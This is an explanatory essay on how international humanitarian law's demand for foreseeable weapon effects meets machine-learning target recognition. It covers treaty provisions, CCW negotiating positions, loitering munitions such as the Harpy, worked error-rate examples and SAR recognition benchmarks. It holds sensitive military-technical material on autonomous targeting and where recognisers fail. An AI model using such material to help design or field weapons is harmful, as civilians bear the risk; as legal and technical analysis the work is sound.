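# Machine-learning robustness and the legal demand for predictable weapons

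## The legal demand and the machine-learning terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies and armies have had such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles and shells heading for a ship or a base. Like all weapons, they must be used in accordance with international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict. Several of its rules make sense only if the people who apply them can tell in advance, at least roughly, what a weapon will do. Machine learning makes this harder because a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following instructions an engineer wrote, and researchers have documented many cases in which the behaviour changed when the conditions did. How much foresight the law requires and how much of it current engineering methods can provide both depend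 on what "predictable" means, and lawyers, diplomats and engineers use the word in different senses.

States have given the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), based in Geneva, a formal role in promoting this law. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) explained how an autonomous weapon works. An operator activates the weapon, and its sensors and software then search for anything that matches a target profile, such as the radio signature of a type of radar. A match triggers the attack, so the operator does not know which object the weapon will strike, or exactly where and when. The report cited a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) of 49 existing systems that worked this way. Most ran on simple, rule-based software, attacked objects rather than people, and operated where there were few civilians. In *Autonomous Weapon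 Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC still described that as the general pattern, but it warned that militaries were loosening the limits on where and against what they use such weapons, and were bringing AI into targeting.

### Where the law presupposes foresight

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies chiefly to wars between states. Four of its provisions matter here.

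Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would violate international law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a legal review. The reviewers must predict the weapon's effects in normal use from specifications, test results and perhaps a prototype. Article 36 prescribes no method for making that prediction, no minimum number of trials and no pass mark. For an artillery shell, reviewers can base much of the prediction on ballistics. Software is harder to review because an update can change the weapon afterwards.

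Governments have discussed that problem in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of their expert group, included a new review for any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. According to the United Nations' unofficial speech-recognition transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate preferred "material impact" because it is the more familiar standard in legal review. Under either standard, reviewers would still have to work out the technical question of how much a small change in software changes a learned system's behaviour.

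Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The conditions about the weapon depend on what it is capable of, and the attacker has to assess them before launch.

Experts disagree about what counts as a "specific" objective when a weapon carries a target profile rather than a set of coordinates. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a SIPRI study that drew on a workshop with 27 legal experts, found that some experts accept a class of targets, such as every tank of a certain type in an area, while others hold that an autonomous weapon's objective must be one particular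 target. If a class is enough, the user needs good evidence that the weapon recognises tanks and seldom mistakes anything else for one. If the objective must be a single target, a weapon that searches an area for whatever fits its profile would struggle to meet the requirement, however well its machine-learning model recognises targets.

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because of the word "expected", lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have foreseen when deciding to attack, given the information available at the time. The outcome alone therefore does not determine whether the attack was lawful.

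The word "expected" can mislead readers with mathematical training. In statistics, an expected value is an average weighted by probability, so a 1 per cent chance of 500 deaths has an expected value of five deaths. The treaty contains no such formula. If a commander launched a weapon with that risk, neither the fact that five deaths would have been proportionate nor the possibility of 500 would be enough to decide whether the attack was justified. The article leaves to judgement how much weight an unlikely disaster deserves.

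Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose means and methods so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. With an autonomous weapon, part of this work happens earlier. A commander who approves a launch can check the target profile, the area and the hours of operation, but the machine makes the final comparison between the profile and an actual object. Cancelling the attack requires a communication link and enough time to use it. Bruun and colleagues found agreement that users need at least some knowledge of how the system works and how it will interact with its surroundings. How far in advance users may carry out these duties, and how much they need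 to know, remained in dispute.

None of these four provisions contains the word "predictable" or specifies an acceptable error rate or level of statistical confidence. According to United Nations transcripts, the British delegate said at the UN session in September 2026 that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers and policy documents use all three widely. Lawyers infer a need for predictability from the duties to direct, limit, expect and verify. This inference is sound because a person who has no idea what a weapon will do cannot perform any of those duties, but it does not establish a numerical threshold for predictability.

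### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, China, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not. Customary law partly makes up for this, because it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It consists of practices that states generally follow in the belief that the law requires them. The ICRC has published a numbered list of the rules it considers customary, and Bruun and colleagues match most of the provisions above to rules on that list.

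| Provision of Additional Protocol I | States that have joined | States that have not |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review, Article 36 | Treaty duty | Customary status in dispute; some states review weapons as policy |
| Indiscriminate attacks, Article 51(4) | Treaty duty | Custom, on the ICRC's list as Rules 11–13 |
| Proportionality, Article 51(5)(b) | Treaty duty | Custom, on the ICRC's list as Rule 14 |
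| Precautions, Article 57 | Treaty duty | Custom, on the ICRC's list as Rules 15–19 |

Legal review is the weak spot, though it is the stage at which engineers' evidence about a weapon would most naturally reach a lawyer. Membership in the Protocol is a poor guide to how closely a state examines a weapon before soldiers receive it. The United States has long reviewed new weapons under Defense Department policy. Ukraine's delegate told the September session that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some inside it have none, and called weapon reviews an "emerging standard" of international law. Türkiye's delegate was more guarded, saying in a statement in another United Nations transcript that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. She added that Türkiye's acceptance of the group's text did not amount to recognising its "must" provisions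 as settled custom.

### The dispute over a predictability rule

The ICRC (2021) called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It reasons that the surroundings trigger such a weapon at a time and place the user does not know, yet the user has legal duties and can fulfil them only by foreseeing what activating the weapon will do. With some designs, particularly those built on machine learning, even the developers may not know how the software arrives at its output. It concludes that states should rule out the designs and uses whose effects users cannot foresee.

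The December 2025 draft from the UN's GGE on LAWS included a version of this idea, a ban on using a lethal autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in attack, as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends the equivalent paragraph of the July 2026 draft, along with one on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It presents both paragraphs as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

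Other governments think the existing rules are enough. In September 2026, at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Israel said, according to a United Nations transcript of the expert group, that people can exercise judgement without continuous supervision, through system design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. Singapore's delegate said that the legal standard is forward-looking from the moment of decision and does not require "perfect prediction". She argued that constant human control would make no sense for air defence, where an incoming threat leaves only seconds.

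Several states told the expert group that predictability depends on context, which is an objection to treating it as a property of weapons at all. Bruun and colleagues report that the use of unpredictability as a ground for prohibition is still debated for this reason. Predictability does depend on context. The ICRC's 2019 study lists the environment and the complexity of the task, alongside the technical design, as causes of unpredictability, and a recogniser that performs well over open sea may be useless in a port. A ban must therefore refer to conditions of use, as the December draft did, but this is no reason to permit a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate in any of the conditions for which the buyer wants it.

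Article 51(4) very probably forbids the use of such a weapon already, so the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. At the September session, the ICRC's delegate said that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Israel and Singapore could accept much of that. The 2021 proposal goes beyond existing law mainly in the words "understood" and "explained". A state could test a neural network thoroughly enough to know its error rate in every relevant condition and still be unable to explain why the network errs. Existing law does not clearly prohibit fielding a weapon that relies on such a network, but the ICRC's wording might.

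Relying on human judgement also leaves a gap, because a commander cannot work out from experience or common sense how a learned recogniser will treat a vehicle under camouflage netting. The commander depends on what the testers found and on whether they tested the right things. This is presumably why so much of the September debate was about how to word the degree of predictability required. Australia and Singapore wanted systems to be "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable, and Canada suggested effects that users can "reasonably" anticipate. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates kept asking what standard the text required, but none of these delegates offered a figure.

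The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. On 21 November the 128 parties to the CCW agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that they chose that word because some governments objected to "negotiate". They left open whether the instrument will be binding, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding one.

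### Reliability is not predictability

The drafts often pair "predictable" with "reliable", but the two are different properties. Reliability is how often a system performs its intended function without failure under stated conditions. Predictability, as the ICRC used the term in 2019, is knowledge of how the weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, including the resulting effects.

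The ICRC's clearest illustration is the anti-personnel landmine. A good mine is highly reliable because it detonates every time something above a certain weight presses on it. It is also predictable in what the ICRC calls the narrow sense, because the user knows how it works. But the user does not know whether a soldier, a farmer or a cow will step on it, or in which year, so the mine is highly unpredictable in the broad sense, which concerns outcomes. The resulting harm to civilians led states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

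A weapon can also be unreliable but predictable. A torpedo whose motor fails to start one time in five is unreliable, but if it always runs straight when it starts and sinks harmlessly when it does not, a commander can still foresee its effects fairly well. Manufacturers' reliability figures therefore do not measure the predictability that matters under Articles 51 and 57. A figure of 99 per cent may show only how often the weapon fired when something matched its profile, not what that thing was.

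Machine learning mainly damages predictability in the narrow sense. An engineer can state in a sentence what triggers a mine or a rule-based radar seeker, but often cannot do so for a learned recogniser. The user is then uncertain both about what the weapon will encounter and about how the software will classify it. An ICRC (2026) advocacy paper claims that AI "exponentially" increases unpredictability, though the word is used for emphasis and not as a measurement. As the ICRC's 2019 study points out, limits on the task, area and time of operation make outcomes more predictable for both kinds of weapon, because they reduce the variety of things the weapon can encounter.

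### Three readings of the demand

If the law implies some predictability but never defines it, an engineer who wants to comply has to choose an interpretation. Three are worth distinguishing. Their names are this reference's working labels and do not appear in any treaty.

Instance predictability means knowing in advance what the system will do in each case, for example that this weapon, on this flight, will attack that vehicle and leave the bus behind it alone. The duty in Article 57 to verify the target lends some support to this standard, but it is too strict to apply generally. No gunner can say where an individual unguided shell will land, only that most will land within some distance of the aim point, and the law has never banned artillery for that reason. The comparison is limited because the gunner chooses the aim point, while the user of an autonomous weapon may not even know which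 object it will aim at.

Statistical predictability means knowing the system's error rate under stated conditions. It is the nearest match to "expected" in the proportionality rule, and artillery tables provide this kind of knowledge. Rare errors take many trials to measure. A tester might want 95 per cent confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong kind of object less than once in 10,000 encounters. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no error in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, or about 30,000 trials without a single error. No army will run that many live trials, so most of the evidence has to come from recorded data and simulation. The delegates in Geneva also disagreed about simulation. Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to refer to realistic simulations, while the United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary".

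Bounded effects means knowing limits that the harm will not exceed, whatever the system does inside them. A weapon with one small warhead, fuel for twenty minutes and a mechanical lock that keeps it inside an empty stretch of sea has bounded effects even if its recogniser identifies targets badly. This reading fits the phrase in Article 51(4) about effects that nobody can limit, and the measures in the December 2025 draft, which covered types of target, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. Nobody needs to understand the neural network to apply it, but the bound must be low enough to be lawful by itself. One small warhead in a crowded market can cause excessive harm, so the user there still needs to know the error rate, or something better.

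No single reading covers everything in the treaty's text. Bounded effects and statistical predictability together account for most of what the four provisions require, and the verification duty gives some reason to also require knowledge of the individual case where feasible.

### How a machine-learning system gets its behaviour

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might take an infrared image and return "tank", "truck" or "neither", usually with a score for each. Sorting rules written by hand often work for radar signatures but work badly for images. Developers therefore collect many images labelled with the right answers and train the classifier, which means having a computer search for a rule that fits those examples.

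The rule usually takes the form of a neural network, a long formula arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W, adds constants b and applies a simple curve or cut-off σ. The result, σ(Wx + b), becomes the input of the next layer. Training starts from random weights. A loss function L measures how wrong the network's answers are on the examples, and the computer repeatedly shifts all the weights θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the answers on the training examples are mostly right. Nobody chooses which features of a tank the network should use. A developer can print out every weight and still not know whether the gun barrel, the tracks or the mud behind them produced the answer.

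Reinforcement learning trains a program without giving it the right answers. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, typically a simulator, and after each action receives a number called the reward. A designer might give a drone ten points for reaching a waypoint and subtract a hundred for a crash. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action, and it too is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer writes the reward and the simulator, but the behaviour results from training and can be something the designer did not anticipate.

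Such systems can surprise their users even though they usually do not keep learning in the field. Developers usually freeze the weights before release, and the December draft contained a measure against real-time learning that significantly changes a weapon's mission parameters without human intervention. A frozen network can give the same output every time for the same input. An investigator can then replay a mistake afterwards, but a commander needs to know how the network will respond to inputs that nobody has recorded yet.

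### What a test score is evidence of

Developers estimate how a network will do on new inputs by testing it on examples held back from training, called the test set. Suppose a recogniser gets 200 of 10,000 test images wrong. Its error rate is 2 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or about 0.14 percentage points, so the underlying rate is probably between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. This is good evidence of the error rate in use only if the images the weapon receives come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the test images, and the calculation does not check whether they do.

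Suppose 9,500 of those images show vehicles in daylight and 500 show them at dusk, and that the network makes 95 errors in daylight and 105 at dusk. The total is still 200, but the error rate is 1 per cent in daylight and 21 per cent at dusk, so a unit that operates only at dusk faces about ten times the certified error rate. Testing on a million images with the same mixture would measure the 2 per cent average more precisely but would not improve performance at dusk. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. There are several types, and some are harder to spot than a change in daylight.

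The problem can arise even when the network performs as well in the field as in the laboratory. A recogniser might identify 98 per cent of tanks correctly and mistake 2 per cent of civilian trucks for tanks. On a test set with equal numbers of each, only 2 in every 100 vehicles it labels "tank" are trucks. But suppose it is used above a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank and the rest are civilian trucks. Of 10,000 vehicles, it would correctly label 98 of the 100 tanks, but it would also label 198 of the 9,900 trucks as tanks. About two-thirds of the vehicles it would attack are civilian. A commander who used the laboratory figure in a proportionality judgement would underestimate that share by a factor of more than thirty. Anyone with a rough count of the traffic could have calculated this error beforehand.

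## Loitering munitions and the difference between actions and outcomes

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. One of the oldest is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sells for destroying air-defence radars. Its attack rule is simple, but the person who launches it may not know what it will hit or when. With some learned systems, nobody can predict the next move, but the result is almost certain. Either kind of weapon could be called predictable, depending on whether the word refers to actions or outcomes.

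### How a Harpy finds its target

Air-defence crews hide their radars by moving them and switching them off, so an attacker often knows that a region contains radars but not where they are. An ordinary homing missile has little time to search for them. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) reconstructs from public sources how the Harpy does so. Before launch, the operator enters a route or the coordinates of a search area. The aircraft flies there and can stay in the air for up to nine hours while its receiver scans for radar signals in frequency bands the operator has specified. When a signal matches, the Harpy homes in on it and dives without human approval. If the crew switches the radar off in time, the weapon can break off the dive and resume circling.

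A brochure for the current version, IAI's *HARPY NG* (2025), describes it as a "fully autonomous" weapon that attacks "enemy radar targets". The receiver can identify an enemy radar only indirectly, from features of the signal such as frequency, and these are good evidence of ownership only if nobody else in the area operates a similar radar. They also give no information about who lives near the antenna. For these reasons, the ICRC's 2019 study grouped anti-radar loitering weapons with landmines as predictable only in the narrow sense.

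Later designs give the operator a larger role. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, carries a camera, and its operator picks the target on a video feed. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller model that combines a camera with a radar seeker and can abort an attack and try again. IAI lists the original Harpy as in service with several air forces. But Bode and Watts could not establish whether anyone has used it in its autonomous mode, so it is better evidence of what a design permits than of how such weapons are used in war.

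### Forecasting the result without the moves

Spectators can predict that the best chess programs will beat any human player, but they cannot predict the programs' moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the programs do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point about a human champion in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He imagined Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and could not predict Kasparov's moves. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two levels apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either man. His belief in Kasparov's skill was a prediction about the result, that Kasparov would win.

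A comment on the essay's LessWrong version points out that the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict the result of his game, because you also have to know that he is trying to win. In pinball, by contrast, knowing the odds of every bounce is enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom. Forecasting the result of a game like Kasparov's therefore assumes that the player has a certain goal and is good at reaching it under the given conditions. Many thousands of games support both assumptions for a chess program, but the developers of a learned weapon would have to establish them through testing.

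The ICRC's study similarly compares reinforcement learning to a drop of water landing on top of a mountain whose shape you do not know. You can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not its route, its time of arrival or what will happen along the way. Yudkowsky's example makes this kind of ignorance seem harmless, while the ICRC lists it as a risk. The ICRC's view is the better one for weapons, because the houses a weapon destroys on the way to its target are part of the outcome, whereas losing a queen does not matter to a chess player who goes on to win.

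Knowing how a system will respond to each input is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the outcome, because the outcome depends on the system and its surroundings together. The Harpy's user knows how it will respond to any given signal but not which signal will reach it first, and a small difference in where the radars are can change what it destroys. The chess program's user can predict a win without being able to predict its moves, because many different responses to a position lead to a win.

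### A worked example

Suppose an area contains three radars that match a scripted munition's stored profile. Two belong to an air-defence battery and one to a civilian airport. The munition dives at the first match it meets and is equally likely to meet any of the three first, so the chance that it attacks the airport's radar is 1/3. If it does, nothing has malfunctioned, and the attack would count as a success in a reliability test. A second munition sent after the first would raise the chance to 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, and a third would make it certain.

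Suppose a weapon with a learned recogniser misjudges 2 per cent of the objects it encounters, and nobody can predict which ones. It searches a stretch of desert with no civilians or civilian objects in it. The weapon may strike a rock by mistake, but as long as it stays inside the area, the chance of civilian harm is zero. That would be true even if the recogniser were wrong 40 per cent of the time, because it results from the choice of area.

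A fair comparison puts both weapons in the same setting. Suppose the learned weapon meets the three radars in random order, attacks each of the two military radars with probability 0.98 and the airport's civilian radar with probability 0.02, and flies on whenever it does not attack. If it meets the airport's radar first, the chance of hitting it is 0.02. If it meets that radar second, it must already have failed to attack a military radar, so the chance is 0.02². If it meets it third, the chance is 0.02³. The overall chance of hitting the airport's radar is the average of the three, about 0.0068, or 0.7 per cent.

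| Chance of an attack on a civilian object | Two military radars, one civilian | No civilian objects |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted munition, known rule | 33% | 0 |
| Learned recogniser, 2% error rate | 0.7% | 0 |

In the mixed area, the weapon whose behaviour nobody can forecast case by case is almost fifty times less likely to hit the airport. That result depends on the 2 per cent figure being true of this kind of radar in this place, which an average from a test set does not guarantee. The scripted rule has an advantage not shown in the table. A munition that homes only on radar signals will never select a bus or a school, because neither emits any, although its blast could still hit one nearby. A recogniser that works from images might mistake almost anything for a target.

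Predicting the two figures also takes different people. No amount of testing on a range would have revealed the 33 per cent. An intelligence officer who surveyed the radio signals in the area could have found the airport's radar, and the commander could then have narrowed the profile or moved the search. The 0.7 per cent could only come from testers who had tried the recogniser on similar radars.

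### How researchers divide up predictability

In September 2020, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel's study of the subject. According to UNIDIR's announcement, *Mystery Machines* (2020), there was still significant ambiguity about what "predictable" and "understandable" mean for an intelligent system. Holland Michel defined predictability as the "extent to which a system's outputs or effects can be anticipated" (quoted in Bode and Watts). This definition covers both what the system does (its outputs) and what results (its effects).

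He then distinguished technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability concerns whether a system performs its task as accurately and consistently as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions, and it falls as the task or surroundings become more complex or more systems interact. These are close to what this reference calls statistical and instance predictability, respectively.

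By these definitions, the Harpy and the chess program both perform consistently, but the user cannot anticipate their individual actions. They differ in understandability, since an engineer can explain the Harpy's rule but nobody can fully explain the chess program's choices. Their tasks also differ. The chess program's task is to win, which is the outcome its user cares about. The Harpy's task is to hit the source of a matching signal, which may or may not be an outcome the law allows. How useful a high score for technical predictability is to a lawyer therefore depends on how the task is defined.

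*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of the institute's research, states that predictability and understandability are not static or universally measurable. Both depend on the surroundings and on how much the operator can understand. If so, a certificate that a weapon "is predictable" would have to specify who will use it and where.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, combined the two ideas when he addressed the UN weapons talks. His *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016) takes predictability to mean that a weapon behaves as anticipated, within the limits of its task, and produces the intended result. Neither the Harpy in the mixed area nor the chess program would meet this definition. Wallach also warned that machine learning can make a system more accurate at particular tasks while making its overall performance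 harder to predict.

### What Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired, and studied their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers advertise most of them as needing an operator's approval before each strike. Bode and Watts nevertheless concluded that automation had already reduced people's control and judgement over individual attacks, and that it appeared to have made it harder to predict where, when and against whom force is used. They were also concerned about the use of these weapons against people and in populated areas, and about the size of the area in which an attack might land.

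Machine learning can explain little of the unpredictability the study describes, which comes mainly from mobile weapons that search large areas for long periods, as the Harpy does. The study found public references to AI for only two of the weapons it catalogues, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. The catalogue therefore supports the proposed limits on area and duration more directly than the proposed ban on machine learning in targeting functions, which rests on an argument about what opaque software might do. The study acknowledges that relying on public sources seriously limits what anyone can learn about how operators use these weapons, and it calls for states to release more information.

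### Which of the two the law means by "effects"

In ordinary usage, the "effects" that an attacker must be able to limit under Article 51(4) are what a weapon does to people and things. The proportionality rule is also about harm, so both passages refer to outcomes. On that reading, the scripted munition does badly in the area with the airport, even though its rule is public, and the opaque recogniser does well in the desert.

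Another part of Article 51(4) looks more like a test of behaviour, because it concerns whether the user can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that it is hard to see how a significantly unreliable or unpredictable weapon could meet this requirement. But directing a weapon does not require knowing its every move. A pilot who fires a guided missile at a bunker has directed it without knowing how its fins will turn.

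This reasoning leads easily to the view that only outcomes matter. Commanders have never been able to predict which doorway a soldier will use, so they rely on training, orders and past performance instead. *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020), a Georgetown law article, argues that learning weapons may comply better with humanitarian law if no human has to approve their attacks in advance. It discusses several theories, including that of Alan Schuller, a military lawyer who held that people must be able to reasonably predict that a weapon will comply with the law but need not predict anything more specific. The case for this view is partly humanitarian, because if a machine makes fewer mistakes than frightened or angry soldiers do, a rule that rejects it for being opaque will lead to more civilian deaths.

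This argument is sound only if the outcome forecast covers the relevant harm in the conditions where the weapon will be used. A chess program's record comes from games with the same rules and board, but a weapon's record may come from places unlike the one where it is used next. In a hypothetical case from the lawyer Matt Scherer's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (2016), an autonomous weapon that has fought without incident in several places is sent to support a platoon in Sana'a. It fires on a house because houses with similar features had often hidden snipers in an earlier war, and it kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that glare from a glass building made the house a poor sniper position. All three officers involved had seen the model perform well, and Scherer thinks it would be hard to show that any of them should have known what it would do.

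He concluded that users need to be trained in how the model learns and to know what each unit has learned. If developers freeze the software before release, every unit running the same version has learned the same things, so the second requirement becomes much easier to meet. The officers would still have needed to know that the weapon assessed houses by their resemblance to houses elsewhere.

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, make the legal case for foreseeing behaviour, arguing that many duties in humanitarian law presuppose foresight and that using AI with no degree of interpretability is inconsistent with those duties. This is at least partly convincing for precautions in attack. Article 57 also requires an effective warning before attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. A commander who knows only that a weapon will probably destroy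 its target within nine hours cannot tell people which road to avoid, or when. Supervision raises a similar difficulty, because an operator has to decide in time whether to intervene. Learned air-combat programs have flown manoeuvres that nobody programmed, and someone watching one for the first time may be unable to tell a clever tactic from a fault.

A commander can take most precautions without a forecast of the weapon's every move, given reliable information about where it will go, how long it will search, what it tends to confuse and which conditions make it perform worse. Kwik and Van Engers' conclusion therefore seems too strong for cases like the desert, where limits on the area substitute for interpretability, though it is much harder to avoid in a town.

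At an ICRC conference, the technology ethicist Kate Conroy said that a focus on predictability "is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes" (Conroy 2024, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*). She argued that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking harm to civilians in current conflicts, using limited AI that did exactly what they asked. She gave no figures, and her argument does not address the accidents that better foresight would prevent. But she is right that foresight does not restrain someone who accepts the harm. If a commander knows about the airport's radar and launches the scripted munition anyway, the chance of hitting the radar is still one in three, the same as if the commander had never checked.

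Foresight does make a difference to the investigation afterwards. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox of "known unknowns", in which it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated, even though everyone knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail. A commander who had the signal survey and launched anyway could not use that defence.

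## Target recognition outside its training conditions

The learned recogniser in the airport example was the safer weapon only if its 2 per cent error rate held for the radars there. Researchers can test how well an error rate carries over from one set of conditions to another if they have labelled images from both. The longest record of such tests for military vehicles comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US programme of the 1990s whose radar images researchers still use.

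### The MSTAR images and the standard test

The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. An aircraft sends out pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes from many positions into one picture. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, where metal corners and plates reflect the pulses back, with a dark shadow behind it. The points and the shadow both change with the depression angle, the angle of the radar beam below the horizontal. On flat ground, an object of height h has a shadow of length h/tan(depression angle). For a tank 2.2 metres high, that is 8.2 metres at 15 degrees, 7.2 metres at 17 and 2.2 metres at 45.

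*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory paper by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes the collection. A radar from Sandia National Laboratories imaged vehicles near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The public release has 17,096 target images of 23 individual objects. Most are Soviet-designed military vehicles such as the T-72 tank, but one is a bulldozer.

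In the standard test, researchers train a recogniser on images taken at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15. The usual version has 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images of ten vehicle types, and the same individual vehicles appear in both sets. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a survey, found an average accuracy of 96.5 per cent on this version. A modern network did better still, at 99.1 per cent, in tests by Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*

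Such a score measures how well a recogniser identifies the vehicles it was trained on, on the same ground and from almost the same direction. Part of the score comes from the ground, as the next section explains. Every test image shows one of the ten known types, so the test does not measure how often the recogniser would raise a false alarm over an empty field or an unfamiliar vehicle.

People in the programme understood the limitation early. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) wrote that recognisers built on stored examples are limited to the scenarios in their reference data. They favoured a design that uses a model to predict how a vehicle would look in a new situation. Most later researchers instead trained neural networks on the images, and these networks depend on their examples just as the older matching methods did.

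### Steeper angles, other variants and other scenes

MSTAR also has images of four vehicle types at 30 and 45 degrees, and the usual test of steeper angles uses three of these types. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared 18 methods, few of them deep neural networks, that researchers had trained on those three types at 17 degrees. They report an average accuracy of 98.15 per cent at 30 degrees and 76.32 per cent at 45, though the methods in their detailed table average about 96 and 73 per cent. At 45 degrees the best method scored 92 per cent and the worst 36 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three types. An engineer who had only the results for 15 and 30 degrees could easily have concluded that the angle hardly mattered.

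Differences between vehicles of the same type, such as external fuel drums on one T-72 and reactive armour on another, caused less trouble. *SAR Target Image Generation Method Using Azimuth-Controllable Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) reports 94.2 per cent accuracy on unseen T-72 versions, which rose to 98.1 per cent when the researchers added artificial training images made by another network.

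*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger and harder collection. The team, at China's National University of Defense Technology, commissioned drone flights over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain, using two radar bands and four depression angles. They trained networks in one condition and tested them in another. The table gives the results for three networks; guessing among the 40 types would score 2.5 per cent. HiViT and SARATR-X have the same design, but SARATR-X had extra training on radar images.

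| What changed between training and test | ConvNeXt | HiViT | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.0% | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 88.4% | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| Polarization of the radar waves | 83.1% | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 63.2% | 47.3% | 58.1% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 45° | 45.1% | 32.0% | 41.2% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 21.3% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
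| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 21.1% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 15.8% | 19.5% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who tests weapons on a range and then uses them in a town. The best method Liu and colleagues tried correctly identified 33.6 per cent of the vehicles after the scene changed. Shaya repeated the test with a different training procedure and got 96.8 per cent accuracy on the training scenes and 22.8 per cent on the new ones.

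Shaya also varied the training angles while keeping the total amount of training data constant. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Adding more angles did not help, because each then had fewer images. It might help if every angle had much more data, but Shaya did not test this.

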